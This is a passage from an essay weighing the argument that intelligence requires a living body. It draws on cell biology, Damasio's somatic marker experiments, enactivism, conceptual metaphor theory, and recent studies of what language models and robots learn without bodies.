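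Medlock agrees with the enactivists that needs come before reasoning and that the explanation starts with cells, but he describes what cells do very differently. He says they are "reading data" from their surroundings and working together, and he credits people with inner models. Thompson holds that nothing counts as information for an organism until the organism's own structure and needs make it matter. He treats even the statement that DNA "codes for" a protein as a useful abbreviation of a long chain of chemical events that involves the whole cell. On The Brains Blog, he objected that calling brain activity a "model" conflates being correlated with something in the world and having a meaning.

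Thompson was answering Piccinini, who had written that neuroscientists use internal models to explain how an animal deals skilfully with its environment, and that he knew of no alternative with even moderate success. On this question Medlock is closer to Piccinini than to Thompson. Medlock's word "revealed" also suggests a world that is already there, but this is weaker evidence, because Thompson too says that the mind "discloses" things and does not fabricate them.

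### Shapiro's clever cells

The biologist Medlock does cite, James Shapiro, makes a different claim about cells. Shapiro, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Chicago, argued in *A 21st century view of evolution* (2005) that cells have their own tools for cutting, copying and moving DNA, and regulate how they use them, sometimes in response to stress. He calls this "natural genetic engineering". In his view, much of evolution's novelty comes from cells reorganising their DNA, rather than from a slow build-up of copying errors.

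Biologists agree that cells have tools for changing their own DNA, such as the mobile DNA that Barbara McClintock discovered in maize in the 1940s. Critics such as the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne dispute the suggestion that cells direct these changes towards what would help them. Stress can make mutations more frequent and can affect where they happen, but this does not mean the cell can identify which mutation it needs. Natural selection still has to separate the few useful changes from the rest.

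Several of Medlock's details need correcting:

- **The age of the cells.** Medlock's account is about eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus. Their oldest widely accepted fossils are about 1.65 billion years old, less than half the age Brooks gave for the first life. Bacteria would be a better example of how early cells began adapting to their surroundings.
- **Antibodies.** Duplicating DNA is not the main way that mammals make them. A developing immune cell cuts out stretches of DNA and joins up some of the segments that remain, largely at random, so different cells make different antibodies. Cells whose antibodies happen to fit an invader then multiply. The animal does not pass these changes on to its offspring.
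- **The 43 percent.** This is about the right share of the human genome for DNA that comes from mobile elements, but nearly all of it is now too damaged to move. About a hundred copies of one element, called L1, can still do so, along with some shorter elements that borrow its machinery.

The antibody system adapts very well to unfamiliar threats, but it does so through random variation and selection, which don't require any cell to reason. Medlock could drop Shapiro without much loss, because his argument about needs could start from the fact that a bacterium would need food even if it never rearranged its DNA.

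### Damasio and the gambling task

Damasio matters more to the essay because he offers evidence about people. In a passage from *Descartes' Error* quoted in Science News' *To have a sound mind, a brain needs a body*, he wrote that the body "contributes a content" to the normal mind, in addition to keeping the brain alive. He cautioned, "I am not saying that the mind is in the body."

The book's main example is a patient Damasio calls Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little emotion and made ruinous decisions about work and money. Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links it with the unpleasant bodily state that followed. When a similar choice comes up, the brain brings back some of that state, perhaps as a sinking feeling, and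 the person drops the option before analysing it. Damasio thought that Elliot's injury had broken this link.

His group in Iowa tested the idea with a card game. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without being told how the decks differ. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, but every ten cards from either deck also bring losses of $1,250, for a net loss of $250. Each card from decks C and D wins only $50, but every ten cards bring losses of only $250, for a net gain of $250.

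Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, gave the game to ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They measured small changes in sweating, and stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask what the players thought was going on. Before the healthy players could say that anything was wrong with the bad decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat more before drawing from them. Seven of the ten eventually worked out how the game was arranged, and the other three still chose well. None of the patients sweated in anticipation. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but continued to choose badly.

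Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned players of the same game in more detail and found that those who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices. The sweating might therefore accompany what a player already knows, rather than guide the player before they know anything about the decks. The patients may have chosen badly because they had trouble unlearning a preference. The bad decks begin with several large wins, so a player learns to like them and then has to change course. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-Making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*, rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with similar damage then did as well as healthy players.

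A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive fewer signals from the body. Nick North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, found that people with damage high in the spinal cord played the game normally. Damasio's supporters can point out that some nerves bypass the spinal cord and that hormones still reach the brain through the blood. The hypothesis also includes an "as-if" loop, in which the brain simulates a bodily state without the body changing. This loop makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It is also a concession, because if a simulated body is good enough for a person's decisions, it might be good enough for a machine's.

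There is good evidence that emotion affects decisions, and Elliot's case is difficult to explain otherwise. The gambling task is much weaker support for Medlock's claim that "we think with our whole body", because the patients who played badly all had living bodies and differed from the healthy players in having a brain injury.

### From people to machines

Even if Damasio were right about people, applying his claim to machines would take another argument. Peter Wolfendale, the philosopher interviewed in The Philosopher, warns against turning facts about the human mind into rules for every possible mind. Something can make an ability possible in one creature without being the only way to get it. For example, people locate sounds partly by a shortcut that depends on the distance between their ears, but it does not follow that all thinking must rely on shortcuts fitted to a body.

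In the gambling task, a somatic marker is supposed to make earlier losses influence the next choice. A program could do that by keeping a running average of each deck's results, usually drawing from the deck with the highest average and occasionally trying the others. The averages would settle near a loss of $25 per card for the bad decks and a gain of $25 for the good ones, so the program would end up drawing mostly from the good decks without feeling anything.

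But somebody has to set money as the program's standard of success. Medlock could argue that in ordinary life nobody sets the standard, and that bodily needs provide one, as hunger makes food matter. This is the most persuasive version of his argument, but it leads only to the conclusion that a machine needs some standard of success, which is narrower than the one he draws. It leaves open whether the standard has to come from the machine's own needs.

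### Machines with something to lose

Damasio took up this question after Medlock's essay appeared. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed robots that would regulate their own internal states, as living things do, with self-preservation underlying all their other goals. They drew on work on soft materials, including electronic skins that detect damage or heal themselves. They hoped such robots would have an equivalent of feelings and cope better with changing surroundings. They cite Maturana and Varela's work on autopoiesis, so Damasio, one of Medlock's sources, did use the enactivists' ideas, though in a paper published too late to have influenced the essay.

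In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits that could also change its learning rate, which sets how far each example changes the network's connections. After every hundred images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. For example, if the rate was 0.005 and the network classified the digit as a 7, it compared how well copies of itself did on recent images at rates of 0.0055 and 0.005, and accepted the change only if it helped.

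The researchers then made the world unstable by swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 became a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate, and the needy one was slightly worse. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, about one per hundred images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the needy one kept learning. The needy network raised its learning rate when swaps were frequent, but was slow to lower it when they became less frequent.

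The result is real, but it may have little to do with need. A network whose world keeps changing does better if it can adjust how fast it learns. The experiment compared the needy network with one whose learning rate was fixed and one whose rate drifted at random, but not with one that tried small changes to its rate and kept those that worked. Such a network might have done just as well. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two simple sets of images and did not compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the rate.

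The paper's account of the danger also has a problem. According to the paper, the network is vulnerable because mistaking a digit means mistaking its effect. In the published pseudocode, however, the rate changes according to how the network classifies the digit. If it classifies a 9 as a 4, the rate falls just as it would for a 4. A mistake changes which option the network tests, but the effect always matches the network's classification.

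By 2026 no machine had needs in the enactivists' full sense. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) reviewed the field that May in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They ask whether a system can judge how well it is doing, and whether the standard it uses is its own. A reinforcement learning system can judge its actions by their consequences, even much later ones, but its designers still choose the reward. Some systems reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton consider this a step towards autonomy, but say that standards arising from a machine's own organisation remain "unrealized". They report no experiment showing that such a machine would be more intelligent.

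### Must the body be alive?

Not all enactivists think an autonomous system must be made of organic material. Thompson writes that nothing apparently rules out artificial autonomy. When an architect asked him about a building that maintained itself, he replied that its parts could be non-organic, though engineers were a long way from making one. He requires a system to produce and sustain itself, and to be such that it would fall apart if it stopped doing so. Even a robot that recharges its own battery does not meet this condition, because it does not make the battery or any of its other parts.

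Beaulieu and Kriegman explain why a battery is not enough. An engineer can program a phone to signal that it needs charging, but a phone that runs out of power will work perfectly well once it is recharged, so its organisation doesn't depend on keeping the battery charged. They think a program that had to maintain its own existence could be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. Their closest example of a machine that makes its own parts is an experiment by the cybernetics pioneer Gordon Pask, who grew metal threads in a solution and gave more current to the ones that responded to sound. The threads developed into a kind of ear that he had not designed, although he had decided that sound was what mattered.

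Surviving an interruption cannot be the whole difference, however, because living things can survive one too. Doctors freeze human embryos, which all but stops their chemistry, and thaw them years later, yet nobody thinks the embryos were never alive. A better distinction is that an embryo rebuilds itself once it is warm, while people have to supply every part of a phone.

Wolfendale thinks that people who insist on living tissue confuse several jobs that a human body does at once. The body provides the physical machinery for thinking, connects that machinery to an environment, and gives a person a practical feel for what they can do there. He sees no reason why one living body has to do all of these. People with artificial hands can come to feel them as their own, and a skilled pool player feels the ball at the tip of the cue. But a prosthetic hand belongs to someone who already has needs,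 so it shows only that a living creature can extend its body with dead material, not that a body made entirely of such material could give a machine needs of its own.

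## Concepts from bodily experience, and what AI has learned without a body

Medlock's example of a bodily concept is the concept of a cat. A person thinking of a cat can picture how it moves, hear it purr and almost feel its claw about to scratch. He thought this kind of knowledge was why people need far fewer examples to learn from than machine-learning programs do.

The argument includes two claims, that understanding what a cat is depends on bodily experience and that a learner without such experience has to start from scratch each time. They need separate tests, because a program might lack a person's idea of a cat and still learn quickly.

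The cat is also an easy case, since people can see and touch cats. Medlock does not explain how a body helps people understand things they cannot touch, such as a depression or an argument. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson had proposed an answer decades earlier.

### From containers to moods

Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *Metaphors We Live By*, argue that people understand abstract things largely through conceptual metaphors, which use the structure of one domain, often a bodily one, to make sense of another. In one of their examples, the skin gives each person an inside and an outside, and people apply the same division to rooms, and even to a clearing in a wood, where the trees stop only gradually. They also apply it to states of mind, as when English speakers talk about falling into a depression and coming out of it.

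Johnson later called the pattern behind such phrases an "image schema", a recurring structure in perception and movement that is more abstract than any particular picture. The container schema has an inside, an outside and a boundary. In the metaphor, the depression is the container, the person is inside it, and recovering means crossing the boundary. Some conclusions carry over as well. Someone deep in a hole has further to climb, so it seems natural that someone deep in a depression will take longer to recover.

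Other facts about containers, such as what they are made of, do not carry over. In *Evaluating Conceptual Metaphor Theory*, Gibbs (2011), a psychologist who defends conceptual metaphor, discusses a critic who asked why people who think of theories as buildings never wonder about a theory's stairwells or sprinkler systems. Gibbs replies that only the schematic structure transfers. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless someone can work out beforehand which parts count as schematic.

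Many conceptual metaphors start from culture rather than the body. Lakoff and Johnson say that treating time as money, something to spend or waste, is a habit of cultures that pay people by the hour. English speakers also talk about arguments as if they were wars, with positions to attack and defend. Lakoff and Johnson accept that even people who have never been in a fistfight do this, because the metaphor belongs to their culture. So people can learn the source of a metaphor second-hand, through talk and books, and a machine might be able to do the same.

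Lakoff and Johnson's later book, *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), is closer to Medlock's argument. They argue that reason grows out of bodily capacities and continues to use them. Damasio had made a similar claim about the regulation of the body. Lakoff (1999), in an Edge feature also called *Philosophy In The Flesh*, concluded that people can think "only what our embodied brains permit". Medlock mentions neither book, although he worked with language professionally.

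### What patterns in language can prove

Lakoff and Johnson acknowledged that their evidence came mainly from language. The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected that this made their argument circular, since they inferred metaphorical thoughts from the way people talk and then used those thoughts to explain why people talk that way. A phrase may also have started as a metaphor and stopped being one. When George W. Bush promised to "stay the course" in Iraq, he might have been thinking of the war as a journey or using a stock phrase for not changing plans.

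Gibbs answers that calling such phrases dead does not explain why they fit together so well. People say that couples reach a crossroads, spin their wheels or head in opposite directions, and each phrase matches part of a journey. Linguists have found similar patterns in nearly every language they have examined. But the phrases could also fit together because earlier speakers thought about love as a journey and later ones simply inherited their expressions.

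Hoover (2016), in *Metaphors we may not live by*, searched very large collections of English texts and found that phrases treating time as money were very common. Phrases treating "more" as "up" were fairly rare in the basic forms that would show people using height to understand quantity. This fits poorly with the claim that concepts come from bodily experience, because "more is up" has the more obvious physical source (pouring water into a glass raises the level), while money is a social invention.

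Experiments are better evidence, and their results are mixed. Wilson and Gibbs (2007), in *Real and Imagined Body Movement Primes Metaphor Comprehension*, found that people understood phrases such as "grasp a concept" faster after making a grasping movement, or just imagining one. But one of the field's best-known findings has not held up. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that people judged a sentence about something moving towards them faster when they answered by moving their hand towards themselves. Morey and colleagues (2022) had eighteen laboratories repeat a version of this experiment, and none found a reliable effect. The body may well help people form concepts, but there is little good evidence that they need to use it each time they understand a sentence.

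### What language models know about the senses

Large language models make possible a test that could not be run in 1980. Some of them have been trained on enormous amounts of text and no images or sounds, so whatever they have learned about cats comes from what people have written.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered the senses, including awareness of the body's interior, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body with which to experience words, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience them.

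The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. Across four models and seven general scales, the models did as well as a person in 16 of 28 comparisons. They did so in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those results came from GPT-4.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely connected with vision. This suggests that images help, although GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by testing models trained on images against the text-only models they were built from. They asked 1,400 questions, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and whether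 a person's elbows are higher than their hips when their hands are behind their back.

Training on images raised scores by only 2.32 percentage points on average. Model size mattered much more, with one text-only model scoring 13 points higher than a related model about a tenth its size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model Yang and colleagues tested, got 69 percent right and people got 86 percent, but that model dates from 2024.

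Some of the gap in ratings closes without any new sensory experience. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of words. The match between the model's pattern of similarities between words and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved the model's English ratings, including those for movement, which the Dutch ratings did not cover. But training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form helped very little, so the model may partly have learned how to fill in a rating scale.

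Ratings also leave out what comes to mind unprompted, which was the point of Medlock's cat example. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. People given the same task often mention feelings and inner states, but the models mentioned these less and relied more on associated words. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, while the answers of two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. When the researchers instead asked for ratings on named dimensions such as emotion or touch, the best model reached 0.76, and the estimated human ceiling was 0.89.

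These models seem to have learned a good deal about how bodily experience bears on abstract ideas, but they don't use it as people do. This difference supports Lakoff and Johnson's view of people. It gives less support to Medlock's view of machines, because the larger and more capable models were not reliably closer to people on the listing task. Their greater capability therefore did not come from a more human way of grounding abstract words.

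### Thinking without senses

A model could also give poor ratings of human experience and still have concepts of its own. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. It could still judge that one plus one is two, or prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers thinks we can conceive of such a being without contradiction, and that we should therefore accept it as possible unless something rules it out.

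He considers several things that might, including the theory that all thinking is partly made up of bodily processes. He thinks the evidence supports only the weaker theory that some thinking is. Like Wolfendale, he denies that facts about human minds would settle the matter for all other minds.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp redness, loudness, or what it is to walk or dance. Language would help a great deal, because a being that reads about Barack Obama can think about him without ever seeing him, as most people do with historical figures. By the same reasoning, a text-only system could think about cats and know that they scratch without knowing how a scratch feels.

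Chalmers's argument concerns what is possible in principle, and he does not claim that today's language models think. He also says that a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. Medlock could accept all of this and still say that, in practice, a mind needs a body to start developing. Whether that is right depends on how machines learn.

### Starting from scratch

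Medlock's company, SwiftKey, was working on the technique that overturned his claim about starting from scratch. In 2015 its standard keyboard still counted word sequences, so after "Let's meet at the" it might suggest "moment". That October the company released an experimental keyboard with a neural network that grouped words by rough meaning, so it could suggest "office" or "airport". According to The Next Web's *SwiftKey's new app could one day write entire emails for you* (2015), Medlock hoped the technology would eventually write a whole email reply, though this was a long way off.

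Predicting the next word then became the main training task for large language models. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the network's connections to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This process repeats over a vast collection of text, which nobody has to label. Doing the task well takes more than grammar. To continue the sentence "The cat hissed, so the boy pulled back his", it helps to know that cats scratch and what they are likely to scratch.

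Developers call this stage pretraining, because the same network can afterwards do many other tasks with little or no further training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They put a few worked examples into the prompt and left the network's connections unchanged. Without examples, GPT-3 got about 77 percent of two-digit additions right, and with examples it got all of them right. In another prompt, they defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast. Although GPT-3 had never jumped, it wrote a sensible sentence about an excited little sister doing farduddles during a game of tag.

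In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned images. CLIP could then sort photographs into a thousand categories using only the categories' names. It was as accurate as a well-known earlier network trained for the task on 1.28 million labelled photographs.

So AI systems no longer learn "from scratch each time." They still need a lot of data, but they now need most of it only once, when they are first trained. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read as much text as GPT-3 learned from. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that much language, and bodily experience may be part of the reason.

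Medlock was right that people cope with new problems because most of the hard work is already done, and this is also a good description of what pretraining does for a machine. But he was wrong to doubt that anything except a body could supply such rich preparation.

### The forecast in December 2026

Medlock said that human-level AI was very far off but gave no date. Less than ten years later, AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 it was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In the same month OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026).

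But mathematics is a poor test of embodiment because, like the games and code-breaking that Turing recommended, it needs little contact with the outside world. Paid work is a better test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and animation. Much of this work depends on knowing how things look, fit together and move. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

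That still leaves most of the projects below a professional's standard. Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI has not matched people at everything, but for work done at a computer, "very far off" was a bad forecast, and the lack of a living body has not held these systems back in the way Medlock expected.

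### Second-hand bodies

Someone who shares Medlock's view could reply that AI models still depend on human bodies, because they learned about cats from text, photographs and films made by people who had bodies. Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 posed the problem of how a machine's symbols get their meaning, takes a related position in *Language writ large* (2025). He holds that language models have no sensory grounding of their own, and suggests that constraints built into human language at a large scale may help explain why they do so well. Chalmers likewise says that text gives a model an "indirect sort of sensory grounding".

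This reply is probably right, and it may explain why text turned out to be so useful, but it changes Medlock's claim. He said that the algorithm itself needed an embodied relationship with its environment, whereas the reply requires only that people had such a relationship and wrote about it.

Another reply is that AI systems now act. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, browse the web, make purchases and send email, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). This fits Beaulieu and Kriegman's view that acting in physical space is not special. It even fits the definition of intelligence Medlock gave Patel, which was about processing data from an environment and acting in it. But if sending email counts as embodiment, a machine can be embodied without limbs or anything to lose, and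 little remains of Medlock's argument from cells.

The strongest remaining argument for the importance of the body concerns the human hand. Brooks, whose early robots worked without a model of the world, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies were wrong to expect humanoid robots to learn to handle objects skillfully mainly from videos of people at work. Videos don't record what the fingers feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips struggle even to light a match. Researchers have no record of touch comparable to the huge collections of text and images they used to train AI.

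His argument also exposes a weakness in the reply that AI can learn about bodily experience second-hand, because people can pass on only what they record. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that the models they tested were worst at rating movement, and suggest this may be because people seldom describe it in words.

Robots can still do a lot without a human sense of touch. Two months after Brooks's essay, the company Physical Intelligence described a robot system that used simple grippers to fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. The system started from a model pretrained on images and text, learned to use its arms afterwards, and then improved through its own practice. Medlock, by contrast, expected machines to need a body before they could develop anything like human intelligence.
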